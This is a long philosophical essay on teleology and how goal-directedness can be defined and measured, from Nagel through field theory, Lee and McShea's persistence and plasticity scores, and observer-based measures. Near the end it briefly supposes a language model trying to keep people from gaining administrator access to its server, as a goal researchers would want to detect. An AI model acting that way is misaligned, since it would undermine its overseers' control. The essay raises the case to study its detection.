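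Nagel also denied that teleological language sets biology apart. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recalls his argument that physicists can state classical mechanics in teleological language, using principles under which a quantity takes an extreme value, such as a minimum. Nobody concludes from these formulations that mechanics needs its own logic.

Equivalence is harder to defend for functions than for goals. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel pointed out in 1959 that different mechanisms can serve the same need. For example, a jackrabbit sheds heat through its large ears, while a dog pants and a human sweats. So we cannot deduce that an animal has large ears from the fact that it keeps cool in a hot place. Nagel replied that if we specify the kind of organism precisely enough, only one mechanism is available to it. His main example was chlorophyll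 in green plants.

Salmon doubts that this reply works in general, and plasticity weakens it. If a system can reach its end by several means, no single one is necessary. In the invented figures, the blood stays at 90% even when the kidneys are causing the disturbance, so a steady water content does not show that they are helping. Nagel's translation is safer if it means only that a part contributes to the outcome, not that the outcome would be impossible without it.

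Another difficulty is Nagel's requirement that G be "distinctive" of the system and not accidental. The requirement is sensible, because a system's compensations keep many things steady that nobody would call its goal. But if "distinctive" means "what the system is organised to achieve", the translation still relies on the idea of a goal. A successful translation has to explain "distinctive" in terms of causes and conditions as well.

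Removing the word "goal" also does not prove that the parts of a system explain what the whole does. Kodaj accepts a definition much like Nagel's, in terms of plastic and persistent dispositions, and then asks whether such a disposition could be irreducible to the properties of the system's parts or of anything outside it. He calls this possibility "spooky teleology" and thinks that minds or societies might be examples. We know enough about governors, and probably about kidneys, to rule it out for them. For other systems, whether the parts explain the whole is a scientific question that Nagel's definition does not settle.

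### Intentions and programs

Nagel returned to the subject in his John Dewey Lectures at Columbia University in 1977. He compared three accounts, on which a process is goal-directed because of an intention, a program, or the organisation of the system's parts. He defended the last, which he called the *system-property view*.

On the intentional view, the central case of goal-directedness is someone who has an end in mind and acts to achieve it. Okasha explains that Nagel saw the attraction of this view, since an intention comes before the action. But Nagel objected that we also attribute goals to organisms that have no beliefs or intentions, to parts of organisms such as the kidneys, and to machines. Woodfield had tried to cover these cases by extending the idea of a goal to any process that results from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that when a tadpole turns into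 a frog, nothing in its genetic material resembles a desire or a belief in any useful sense. Okasha agrees about the tadpole, but thinks Woodfield could still be right that attributing goals to it is somewhat anthropomorphic.

The program view, which Nagel associated with the biologist Ernst Mayr, holds that a process is goal-directed if an internal program, such as one written in DNA, guides it to its end. Nagel gave the knee jerk as a counterexample. In his view, a program controls the reflex, but the reflex lacks persistence and we would not call it goal-directed. He also criticised Mayr's distinction between closed programs and open ones, which learning can modify. According to Suppes, Nagel found the distinction clear in general but hard or even impossible to apply in practice. When Mayr tried to exclude merely automatic processes, Nagel answered that applying this rule consistently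 would also exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to count as goal-directed.

Nagel's main objection was that we cannot observe the program. We judge that a bird is looking for food without examining its genes or brain, and Nagel thought such judgements were generally reliable. He therefore took them to be based on the behaviour itself. Suppes agreed with him on this point in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*.

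Okasha replies that Nagel confused how we recognise a goal with what it is to have one. A doctor can recognise measles by the rash, but having measles consists in being infected with a virus, and people had the disease long before anyone could detect the virus. Similarly, we might recognise goals by watching behaviour even if having a goal consists in being controlled by a program.

This reply seems right, and Nagel's argument also counts against his own view. He defined goal-directedness by the organisation of a system's parts, but we cannot see that organisation by watching a bird, just as we cannot see its program. Physiologists had to discover what the kidneys and muscles do for the blood. If a definition may mention only what we use to recognise goals, it cannot mention primary and adaptive variations among hidden organs either.

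Okasha's reply does not answer the knee-jerk objection to the program view, because that objection is about which processes have goals, not how we find out. A defender of the view still has to say what distinguishes a program with a goal from one that merely triggers a fixed movement. If the answer is the obvious one, that a program with a goal produces persistent behaviour, then persistence explains part of what the program was supposed to explain.

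## Guidance by external fields, and how to measure persistence and plasticity

Nagel explained goal-directedness by how a system's parts compensate for one another, while the biologist Daniel McShea explains it by something outside the system. In his *field theory*, introduced in 2012 and developed with Gunnar Babcock since 2021, a goal-directed entity moves or changes inside a larger structure, or *field*, that directs it. A homing torpedo's field is the sound spreading out from the ship. On this view, the torpedo is plastic and persistent because the sound reaches it almost wherever it starts or strays.

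Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, present this as a regularity that an engineer might notice, not as a definition. The goal-directed systems they examine all seem to work this way, though exceptions are possible.

McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, adds that the entity must be partly free, in the sense that local forces can make it wander. He places persistence and plasticity at intermediate levels of freedom and direction. An entity has to stray before it can recover, and it recovers only if the field affects it strongly enough. McShea uses a helium balloon to show how a larger structure can direct something without fixing its every move. If someone moves the balloon three centimetres to the left, the atoms inside move the same distance left on average, but at any given moment a particular atom may be flying to the right. Babcock and McShea (2023)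 hold that freedom in this sense is compatible with determinism.

### How a gradient guides a bacterium

The bacterium *E. coli* cannot aim at food. It swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. If the food gets more concentrated as it swims, it tends to swim for longer before tumbling, so its runs towards the food last longer than its runs away from it.

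Suppose, for simplicity, that the bacterium can swim only towards the food or away from it. Runs towards the food last 1.1 seconds on average, and runs away from it last 1 second. Each direction is equally likely after a tumble, so on average, every 2.1 seconds of swimming brings the bacterium closer to the food by the distance it swims in 0.1 seconds. This is slow, but it works from anywhere in the gradient, including wherever a current carries the cell. In water with no gradient, runs in both directions are equally long on average, so the bacterium has no overall tendency to move either way.

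Babcock and McShea distinguish two kinds of cause in such cases, *mechanism* and *guidance*. The mechanism is the bacterium's receptors and its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it, and field theory treats it as indispensable. Guidance requires information about where the goal is, and they hold that only the gradient can supply this.

In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) cite an experiment on dung beetles as evidence that mechanism is not enough. A dung beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, because other beetles there might steal it. Researchers fitted some beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky. These beetles became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight lines.

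Field theorists also argue that a system without a field would be too fragile. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, imagine a beetle whose brain stores every footfall it needs to get away from the pile. A stone that knocked it sideways could ruin the sequence. But a fixed sequence of steps is the weakest alternative to a field. A ballistic missile can steer with gyroscopes and accelerometers alone, working out its position from its own movements and correcting its course after a gust, with no signal from the target. Its errors build up over time, so an external signal is often better, but a stored target and a running estimate of position can also produce persistence.

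### Embryos and human wants

Embryos are a harder case because they seem to guide themselves. Babcock and McShea argue that genes, the obvious internal guide, cannot provide information about where a cell is or what distant cells are doing, because genes sit inside single cells and contain no map of the body. Cells get this information from *morphogenetic fields*, which are often large gradients of substances that many cells secrete together. McShea and Babcock give the example of a young fruit fly embryo, in which gradients of messenger RNA stretch from one end to the other. Differences in concentration along these gradients guide how the body divides into segments and where the head and limbs form.

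Their most striking evidence comes from the biologist Michael Levin's work on flatworms. If experimenters cut off a worm's head and tail and alter the electrical state of the remaining piece, it can grow a head at each end. If they then cut off both heads, it grows two heads again, although its genes have not changed. So genes alone do not determine which body the worm rebuilds, though Babcock and McShea grant that whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat depends mainly on its genes. A gradient lets a cell respond to its position, but how it responds depends on its genes.

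Human wants are even harder to explain. Someone who wants to buy bread may think about her car keys, then the traffic, and then spend twenty minutes on the phone with a friend, but afterwards she returns to her errand. Babcock and McShea follow David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. They propose that a want is a field in the brain that is larger than the thought processes it surrounds and keeps nudging them back towards buying bread.

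McShea calls this speculation. His evidence is that wants change more slowly than thoughts and that we cannot easily change them at will. But a stored instruction could also change slowly, without surrounding anything. Some neuroscientists describe volition as a chain of causes running from one brain area to another, without the nesting the theory needs. Babcock and McShea point out, however, that others doubt these models and that little is known.

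### Whether the guidance is really external

Field theory is *externalist* because it places the guiding field outside the thing it guides. Aristotle held that an artisan directs the making of a hammer from outside, whereas an oak grows according to an inner nature. Babcock and McShea think his account of artefacts fits everything that has a goal, if gradients and magnetic fields count as guides alongside artisans.

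McShea and Babcock call morphogenetic fields and wants external, even though both are inside the organism, because "inside" and "outside" make sense only relative to a level. A morphogenetic field is outside the cells it guides but inside the embryo. *Agency as Internal Control* applies the same idea to two swimmers moving away from a beach, one dragged out to sea by a rip current and the other escaping from noisy children. The want that directs the second swimmer's muscles is part of the swimmer, and Babcock and McShea call something an agent to the extent that the fields guiding it are its own. By this standard, a bacterium wandering aimlessly in plain water until it starves has more agency than one on its way to food. They accept this result because they don't think more agency is always better.

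Their reply makes the theory consistent, but it also narrows the disagreement with internalists. If a guide can be anywhere in an organism as long as it is larger than what it guides, both sides can agree that organisms often guide themselves. Babcock and McShea try to keep the theory externalist by tracing internal fields to larger ones outside. For example, the smell of a bakery can prompt the want for bread. They trace a fear of spiders that infants seem to have before any bad experience to the ecology in which our ancestors evolved. But McShea observes that natural selection does not direct a bacterium while it swims. It does not direct a frightened child either, so it can explain where the fear came from but not what guides the child now.

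A more serious objection is that the entity is guided mostly by its own sensors and organisation. Sea turtles use the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched. Two turtles from different beaches can start from the same place in the same field and swim in different directions, so the difference between their goals must lie in the turtles. The beetle is an even harder case for the theory. The sky looks the same wherever the dung pile is, although Babcock and McShea write that only the light in the sky carries information about the pile's location. The light gives the beetle a fixed direction to steer by, but whether steering by it takes the beetle away from the pile depends on where the beetle started and which heading it is keeping.

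Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, in which an organism moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They reply that there are probably two goal-directed processes. The light guides the movement, and if the switching is also persistent and plastic, a larger field inside the organism probably guides that. They concede a good deal here, because the light is the same at both stages and so cannot be what reverses the organism's movement. Field theory explains well how a system finds its goal, but not why it has that goal.

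*Living systems are targeted* (2025) also challenges field theory. It describes the theory as treating every system as a by-product of its relations to fields, and groups it with views that explain the ends of living things in non-normative terms, that is, without any standard of what is good or bad for them.

Another worry is that almost anything can count as a field. Caribou often migrate to escape mosquitoes. A mosquito is much smaller than a caribou, but Babcock and McShea count the whole mosquito population as a field because it surrounds the herd and, like a chemical gradient, is thinner in some places than others. They argue that the idea of a field is no more permissive than that of a mechanism. They do exclude a collision between two billiard balls, since neither ball surrounds the other, but they grant a ball rolling in a bowl a minimal degree of goal-directedness.

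If we can nearly always find some larger structure around a goal-directed system, finding one is only weak evidence for the theory. Experiments like the one with the beetles are better evidence, because blocking the view of the sky might have made no difference.

### Two measures

On McShea's view, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and Lee and McShea devised two ways to measure it. Neither depends on field theory. Their measure of persistence is

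P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where N is the number of moves an entity makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the probability that a random move would do so. The top of the fraction is how much better than chance the entity does, and the bottom is the most by which it could beat chance. If 70 moves out of 100 are good and R is 0.5, then P = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. An entity that moves at random scores about 0, and one that always gets closer scores 1.

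R depends on the layout of the space. On a grid where an entity can move up, down, left or right, two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal, so R is 0.5. If the entity is in the same row as the goal, only one move does, so R is 0.25. In that case, 70 good moves in 100 give P = 0.6. In a corner, every available move may lead closer, which makes R equal to 1 and leaves P undefined, because pursuit can't be distinguished from chance.

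Persistence can also vary with distance. Suppose a blindfolded person can smell a pizza from up to ten metres away. He will head for it within that range and wander at random beyond it. Lee and McShea therefore divide the space into bands and calculate P separately for each.

Their measure of plasticity is

Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of a line relating the length of the entity's path to its starting distance from the goal. If it starts 10, 20 and 30 metres away and travels 20, 40 and 60 metres to get there, S is 2 and Q is 0.5. An entity that always goes straight to the goal scores 1. Biologists who study animal movement already used a similar ratio, of straight-line distance to path length. Lee and McShea do not simply ask whether the entity arrives, because on an unbounded line or flat grid even a random walker eventually will.

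Their instructions also require the line to pass through zero. Without this requirement, an entity that wandered for 100 metres before direct approaches of 10, 20 and 30 metres would get a perfect score, because its paths of 110, 120 and 130 metres give a slope of 1. With the line through zero, its score is about 0.19.

Someone can score high on one measure and low on the other. Lee and McShea show this with a thought experiment about two people, to which we have added numbers. One person zigzags so widely that each one-metre step brings her only ten centimetres closer to her goal. Every step is good, so P is 1, but her path is ten times longer than necessary, so Q is 0.1. The other person repeatedly takes nine random one-centimetre steps, then a one-metre stride straight towards his goal. On average, 5.5 of every ten moves are good, so P is 0.1, but he walks only 1.09 metres for each metre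 of progress, so Q is about 0.92.

Neither measure requires anyone to disturb the entity. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance only leaves the entity at a new point, so they treat persistence as a tendency to move closer to the goal from any point. But an arrow that flies undisturbed gets closer to its target all the way and scores 1 for persistence, although it would not recover from a gust. An entity that never strays also gets the highest score, whereas in McShea's theory, persistence occurs at intermediate levels of freedom.

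### Bacteria in a channel and a finger on a hot plate

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where a chemical that attracts the bacteria was more concentrated towards one end. They noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second and divided the channel, about 1,000 units long, into bands of 100 units. R was 0.5 throughout. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (about 52%) led up the gradient, which gives P = 0.045.

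Most of the bands scored about 0.04. Those at the two ends differed, probably because of how the researchers had selected the tracks. The imaginary bacterium with runs of 1.1 seconds and 1 second would score 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05, so a score of 0.04 requires a slightly smaller difference between runs. Every band between 100 and 1,000 had a positive score on each of the three days of recording, which suggests that this small bias was not due to chance.

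To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew a goal line across the channel and compared the paths of bacteria that reached it. With the line at 300, S was 1.401 and Q was 0.714. With the line at 100, nearer the high end of the gradient, S was 1.994 and Q was 0.502.

These scores are surprisingly high. If a bacterium's moves are all about the same length and 52% of them go the right way, it gains only about 4 units for every 100 it swims. Its path should then be about 25 times its starting distance on average, but the slopes suggest one and a half to two times. Using median path lengths explains some of the gap, because a few very long paths raise an average much more than a median. Most of the rest is probably because the paths came only from bacteria that reached the line during the recording. These were a small share of the total, and they must have swum fairly straight.

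Lee and McShea acknowledge this selection but see no reason to expect a systematic bias in the slope. The arithmetic suggests a large one. Researchers could check by repeating the recording without the attractant. Bacteria that crossed the line by luck within a few seconds would also have short paths, and researchers could use their score to estimate how much of the 0.714 is due to selection.

In the second demonstration, one person searched by touch for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. He made 40 searches, each with the source in a new place, always starting at the centre and moving one finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid. On average, he began to feel the warmth about four units from the source. When he was between one and two units from it, 89 of his 136 moves were good and R averaged 0.38, so P was 0.44. At moderate distances, up to about 12 units, P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

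He still scored above zero at most distances where he could not feel the heat. He could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn back from them towards areas he had not tried, which often took him closer to the source. A positive score therefore does not show that signals from the goal are guiding the search. Scores at the largest distances are unreliable because they depend on very few moves, with only two in the one band that had a perfect score.

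His plasticity was 0.176, because each extra unit of starting distance added nearly six steps to his path. The score is low partly because the path follows a grid. A source three units across and four units up is five units away in a straight line, but the shortest route along the grid takes seven steps, so even a perfect searcher would score less than 1.

The person scored higher than the bacteria for persistence and lower for plasticity, but Lee and McShea refuse to rank them. The scores depend on the surroundings as well as on the organism, and both differed between the two experiments. They remark that the problem for a person in the bacteria's channel would be drowning, not food. A fair comparison would be hard to design, because the setups would have to be alike in the ways that matter to each species. It would be easier to compare two related species of migrating bird, or two generations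 of a floor-sweeping robot.

### Degrees, components and limits

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The search for heat supports this, because the same person with the same goal was much more persistent near the source than far from it. They also conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, much as there may be several kinds of intelligence. Their data support this less well. They point out that the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had high persistence and low plasticity, but the bacteria's high plasticity may come mostly from the choice of paths. The thought experiment about the two people is better evidence that persistence and plasticity are different properties.

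Q is calculated only from paths that reach the goal, so it doesn't measure how often the entity fails. A torpedo that hit the ship on only one launch in ten would still have a perfect score for plasticity if it took a straight path each time it hit. Reports of Q should therefore include the success rate.

Both measures require the measurer to know the goal already. Lee and McShea chose the lines at 300 and 100, which the bacteria were not heading for, and the score changed with the choice. They do not claim that the measures can identify a goal-directed system, and they set no score above which something counts as one. The measures also do not cover movement away from something, such as a rabbit running from a fox. This excludes one of field theory's main examples, the beetle leaving the dung pile.

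## Views that locate the goal elsewhere

Lee and McShea can measure how well a system pursues a goal only after someone has said what the goal is. Some philosophers and biologists think persistence and plasticity could never settle what the goal is, because it lies in an inner state, an evolved program, the way an organism maintains itself, an irreducible property of the system, or the mind of an observer. On all these views, reaching the same outcome under perturbation is at most a sign that a system has a goal.

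Suppose that a system reaches the same outcome under every disturbance anyone can devise, but lacks a feature that one of these views requires for having a goal. Someone who defines goals by persistence and plasticity will say that the system has a goal. Someone who holds the other view must deny this or explain why the case could never arise.

### A state that represents the goal

In *Teleology* (1976), Andrew Woodfield started from a person who wants something. The want specifies its object, so it explains both why the person acts and what the action is for. Woodfield then extended the idea to inner states that resemble wanting, a step that Nagel rejected. Fred Adams explored a related proposal in 1979. As Tugby describes it, every goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal state, and this representation determines the goal even if the system never reaches it. Tugby objects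 that simple systems don't seem to represent anything. A thermostat's dial might stand for 20 degrees, but no separate part of a steam engine's governor stands for the right speed.

Okasha reaches a similar position by asking what goal-directed processes have in common. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help explain how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Both processes reliably reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but this similarity may be superficial. Okasha concludes that their mechanisms must have something in common if such processes form a natural kind, a class whose members share an underlying nature.

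Okasha also points out that human behaviour often lacks persistence and plasticity. People pursue a goal for a while, then change their minds or give up, but nearly everyone still counts their deliberate actions as goal-directed. He thinks these actions qualify because they come from a mental representation of a goal. The best candidate for a shared mechanism is therefore an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the endpoint and helps to produce the process. For this account to cover the tadpole, however, something in its genome would have to represent an adult frog, which is a controversial idea.

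The invariance theorist can accept that the mechanisms differ. A sundial and a quartz watch have almost no parts in common, but both tell the time, and we can check how well they do it. Goal-directedness may likewise be a real pattern that many mechanisms produce. She can also say that a person who gives up at the first closed shop is persistent only within a narrow range. This reply is less convincing for someone who drops a plan on a whim, without meeting any obstacle.

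Hunting spiders of the genus *Portia* take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the ground before setting out. Experiments suggest that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule, which depends on whether it can see horizontal lines, rather than by planning a route. Okasha concludes that explaining the detours by beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic and would hide how the spider finds its way.

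The invariance theorist still counts reaching the prey as the spider's goal, and takes the rule to explain how the spider achieves it. She can add that such a rule should fail in surroundings where the lines are misleading. A spider that reached its prey there too would need more information about its surroundings, and perhaps a representation. So the lack of a representation may show up in behaviour, because the spider would succeed in a narrower range of surroundings.

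### Making a reward worthless

Psychologists who study animals often use "goal-directed" in a stricter sense, for behaviour that comes from something like a belief and a desire, which excludes an insect flying towards a light. Okasha sets out two criteria proposed by Anthony Dickinson. Under the *goal criterion*, an action must depend on whether the animal currently wants its outcome. Under the *instrumental criterion*, it must depend on whether the action still causes the outcome. For example, if an experimenter makes food follow a different action, the animal must be able to learn this.

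*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson 1981) reports the experiment behind the goal criterion. (This Adams is the psychologist Christopher Adams.) Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and also received another kind whether or not they pressed. In one version the two foods came on different days, and in the other they alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever but gave them no food. In both versions, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

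The control group had also acquired an aversion, and later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. Pressing produced no food during the test, so the rats could not have learned there that the lever now brought something unpleasant. They must have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad. If the reward had only strengthened a movement, they should have kept pressing as before.

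*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which highly trained rats keep pressing for a pellet that they would refuse if offered it. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Repetition alone does not always produce one. In one experiment, Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press during a 30-second tone. Pressing became a habit in rats that could earn food during every tone. In rats that could earn food during only a random half of the tones, pressing still fell after the food lost its value, even though both groups had received the same number of rewards. Bouton suggests that the rats paid less attention to what they were doing when the reward was predictable. Habits can become goal-directed again, for example after an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings.

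A good argument for the representation view is that a rat might get past every obstacle between it and the lever and still be pressing out of habit. To find out whether it is, an experimenter has to change the value of the outcome, not the difficulty of reaching it. If the view is right, a system could pass every test with obstacles and fail this one.

The invariance theorist can describe the outcome as eating food that agrees with the rat, rather than just obtaining pellets. Making the pellets repulsive is then another perturbation, which one rat compensates for and the other does not. But the first rat adjusts before the lever has delivered any bad pellets, so it must have some record of which food the lever produces. The theorist should therefore accept that some kinds of compensation require an inner record of the outcome, but deny that every goal requires one.

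Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn a new causal relation. He doubts that any list of behavioural criteria will be complete, and would look for behaviour so flexible and complex that no simpler explanation works. The *Portia* spider shows how hard it is to judge, before doing the experiment, whether a simpler explanation would work.

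### An evolved program

Mayr's program view also places the goal inside the system. He called a process *teleonomic* if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint, where it stops. His examples, which Okasha collects, include the cell divisions that produce eggs and sperm, a bacterium's movement towards oxygen, and the salmon's journey home. By contrast, he called a process *teleomatic* if it reaches its end automatically through physical laws, as a falling stone does.

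The program exists before the process begins, so the future does not have to cause the present, and natural selection explains where the program came from. Mayr granted that negative feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint, but thought it only makes the process more precise. He considered the essential feature to be a mechanism that starts the process.

Okasha argues that modern genetics has made Mayr's genetic program "at best a metaphor". Cells switch genes on and off in response to their surroundings, so the genome reacts to events as well as directing them. Mayr allowed for "open" programs, but this does not solve the problem, because even an open program is supposed to start the process. In Okasha's view, comparing the genome to a computer also gives genetic causes priority over environmental ones without evidence. He would keep Mayr's idea that something inside the system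 specifies the goal, but replace the program with a representation.

Computer programs wait for input and do different things depending on what they receive, so sensitivity to surroundings is not a decisive objection by itself. Levin's flatworms are a more direct difficulty, because they grew two heads and then regrew both although their genes had not changed.

If the genes contain the program, Mayr's view implies that the worm's goal is still a body with one head, and that it has missed this goal twice. The invariance theorist would judge the goal by what the worm rebuilds. If it kept restoring two heads after different cuts, she would say that its goal had changed, and she could predict what would grow back after the next cut. A defender of Mayr could count the electrical state as part of the program, but biologists would then have to find out what the worm restores before they could say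 what the program contains.

### Keeping oneself going

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, build their account on the difference between a torpedo, which comes to no harm that matters to it when it misses its ship, and a falcon, which will starve if it keeps missing its prey. A living body constantly rebuilds itself, and its organs rely on one another to do so. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump blood, so the standard by which the heart can fail comes from the body, not from an observer.

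Barandiaran and Rama extend this idea to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. Over time, an animal's habits come to depend on one another and form a network, which is its identity as an agent. The animal's ultimate goal is to maintain this network, and smaller goals serve larger ones. For example, someone who wants ginger ale at a party has to get a glass and the drink, and may try a café if there is none in the fridge.

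They describe a goal as a temporary *attractor*, a state towards which a system tends from a range of starting points. But if this were the whole account, a system could never fail, because whatever state it ended up in would count as its goal. The main goal of every living thing would then be to die. Barandiaran and Rama therefore set requirements for the whole course of an action:

- **How it starts.** The goal must begin to shape the behaviour. Someone out walking who happens to find a 50-euro note was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
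- **How it adjusts.** The behaviour must be persistent and plastic, though Barandiaran and Rama use other names for these abilities.
- **How it ends.** After succeeding, the agent must move on to something that fits its other goals. After failing, it must try again in a way that takes account of the goal, or give up and turn to another goal that makes sense for it. Repetition can be sensible, as when someone knocks on a door several times, but a broken washing machine that runs the same program over and over is not pursuing anything.

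They apply this account to a mistake that infants make at about eight to twelve months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches, but after a few seconds' delay the infant reaches for A. The mistake becomes more common with more trials at A and less common if infants are standing when they search at B. If an infant has been going to its left to reach A and someone moves the infant to the other side of the table, B is now on its left and it finds the toy.

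Barandiaran and Rama hold that the infant's goal is to find the toy, and that searching at A, once a means to that goal, no longer fits it. An observer might instead conclude that the infant's goal is only to reach to the left. Barandiaran and Rama's requirement about endings suggests a test. An infant that wanted only to reach A should be satisfied when it gets there, but one that wanted the toy should keep looking or show frustration.

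Suppose a robot completes its task under every disturbance and then stops. On this account, it may only have followed instructions toward an end its designers care about. Even if it changed its methods after each failure, it would have no goals of its own unless success and failure mattered to an organisation it was maintaining.

The invariance theorist can adopt the requirement about endings, since an experimenter can observe what a system does after success and failure without knowing whether it maintains itself. But she would distinguish having a goal from having a stake in it. The torpedo, unlike the falcon, pursues something in which it has no stake. Some animals also pursue goals that destroy them. Pacific salmon die soon after they swim upstream to spawn, so the journey does not sustain them for long. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that the journey maintains the salmon's behavioural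 identity while it lasts, but then it is hard to name a persistent behaviour that would not maintain an identity in this sense.

### An irreducible power

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call properties like fragility *dispositions* or *powers*, and some regard powers as basic features of the world. Tugby suggests that the goal-directedness of a complex system is a plastic and persistent power of this kind. He turned to this view because of counterexamples to definitions based on what a system would do in other circumstances. A power is directed at its result whether or not the result ever occurs, so a falcon that never catches anything can still have the goal of catching prey.

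Philosophers who accept powers disagree about what a power's directedness is. Some compare it to thought, which can be about things that do not exist. Others regard it as a relation between properties, such as fragility and breaking, which holds even if no particular glass breaks. Kroll treats being directed at an end as basic and explains dispositions in terms of it. Tugby surveys these options without choosing between them.

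On any of these versions, a system could show complete outcome invariance and still lack the goal if something else produced the invariance. For example, airline staff may keep rerouting a suitcase until it reaches its owner, but the power to get it there belongs to the staff. The invariance theorist can agree that the suitcase lacks the goal, because Powers's test for a controlled variable requires the correction to come from the system being tested.

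It is harder to construct a case on which the two views disagree. Tugby allows that a system's goal-directed power may rest on the lower-level powers of its parts, though he denies that this reduces it to them. If so, two systems with the same parts in the same arrangement and surroundings would presumably have the same goals, and no experiment could show that only one had the extra power. The views disagree about the order of explanation. For Tugby, the falcon's goal of catching its prey explains why it would change course if the prey turned, whereas for the invariance theorist, having that goal consists in being organised so that it would change course.

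Tugby's order is closer to how we ordinarily talk, but naming a power explains little. Saying that a drug has a power to make people sleepy doesn't help explain why it makes them sleepy. The view also needs a threshold for how plastic and persistent a power must be, since nearly every power would be goal-directed if the threshold were low enough. Its main advantage is that it allows a system to have a goal it never reaches.

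### The observer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question through prediction. We can predict what a chess program will do by assuming that it wants to win and will choose good moves, without knowing how it works. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. Okasha explains that, on Dennett's view, we should ask whether it is useful to treat behaviour as coming from beliefs and desires, and that it is a mistake to ask whether it really does or only looks as if it does.

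Okasha raises a more sceptical possibility: if goal-directed processes turn out to share no inner mechanism, we may be projecting goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that people tend to see purposes where there are none, starting in early childhood. A firefly's courtship display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the production of immune cells may have nothing in common except that each looks to us as if someone had intended the result. The ethologist David McFarland went further and held that even our belief in our own goals is a delusion produced by natural selection.

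These views have different implications for a system that reaches the same outcome under every disturbance. If a thermostat always keeps a room at 20 degrees, but an engineer can predict it just as well from its wiring, a follower of Dennett can say that nobody needs to attribute a goal to it. On the projection view, a process that never strikes anyone as purposeful is not goal-directed, however constant its outcome. The invariance theorist can reply that experimenters often discover goals that nobody suspected. For example, they needed artificial lights to discover the goal of Wright's plankton. The theorist can also argue that if people are too quick to see purposes, they have even more need for a test that can prove them wrong.

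MacDermott and colleagues based their measure of goal-directedness on Dennett's idea. For each level of success, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve it, and then choose the level that best predicts what the system does. Subtracting the accuracy of random guesses gives the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time its score of 0.19:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

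A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could distinguish it from a mouse that goes toward the cheese.

The score depends on which variables the observer includes. If the observer allows a wide enough choice of goals, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of performing its own actions. To avoid this, the observer has to score outcomes and leave out actions, as the invariance theorist recommends. The score also depends on which outcome the observer chooses. MacDermott and colleagues studied a program that behaved optimally in crossing a grid to reach a goal region, and they made the region progressively larger. The score for reaching the region fell, because reaching an easier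 goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But when they inferred the goal from the program's behaviour instead of specifying it, the score stayed high. The program always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal better than the one it had.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that such measures show only how well a model fits a system. They focus on artificial agents, such as a language model that might try to stop people from getting administrator access to the server that holds it. Researchers would like to detect such a goal before it causes harm.

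Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections use variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it turns. They say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. But if every choice leads to an equally good result, the measure does no better than random guessing and gives a score of 0, even in a model where the mouse's choice affects its path. This seems right, because the mouse ends up in the hole whatever it does.

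Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. An experimenter could test each possibility, but there is always a finer description left to test. They also imagine two mice that can each see what the other is doing. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated that. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and calculating the best behaviour quickly becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. This limits the measure, but it doesn't show that the mice's goals depend on the observer, because something can be too complicated to calculate exactly and still be a matter of fact, as the weather is.

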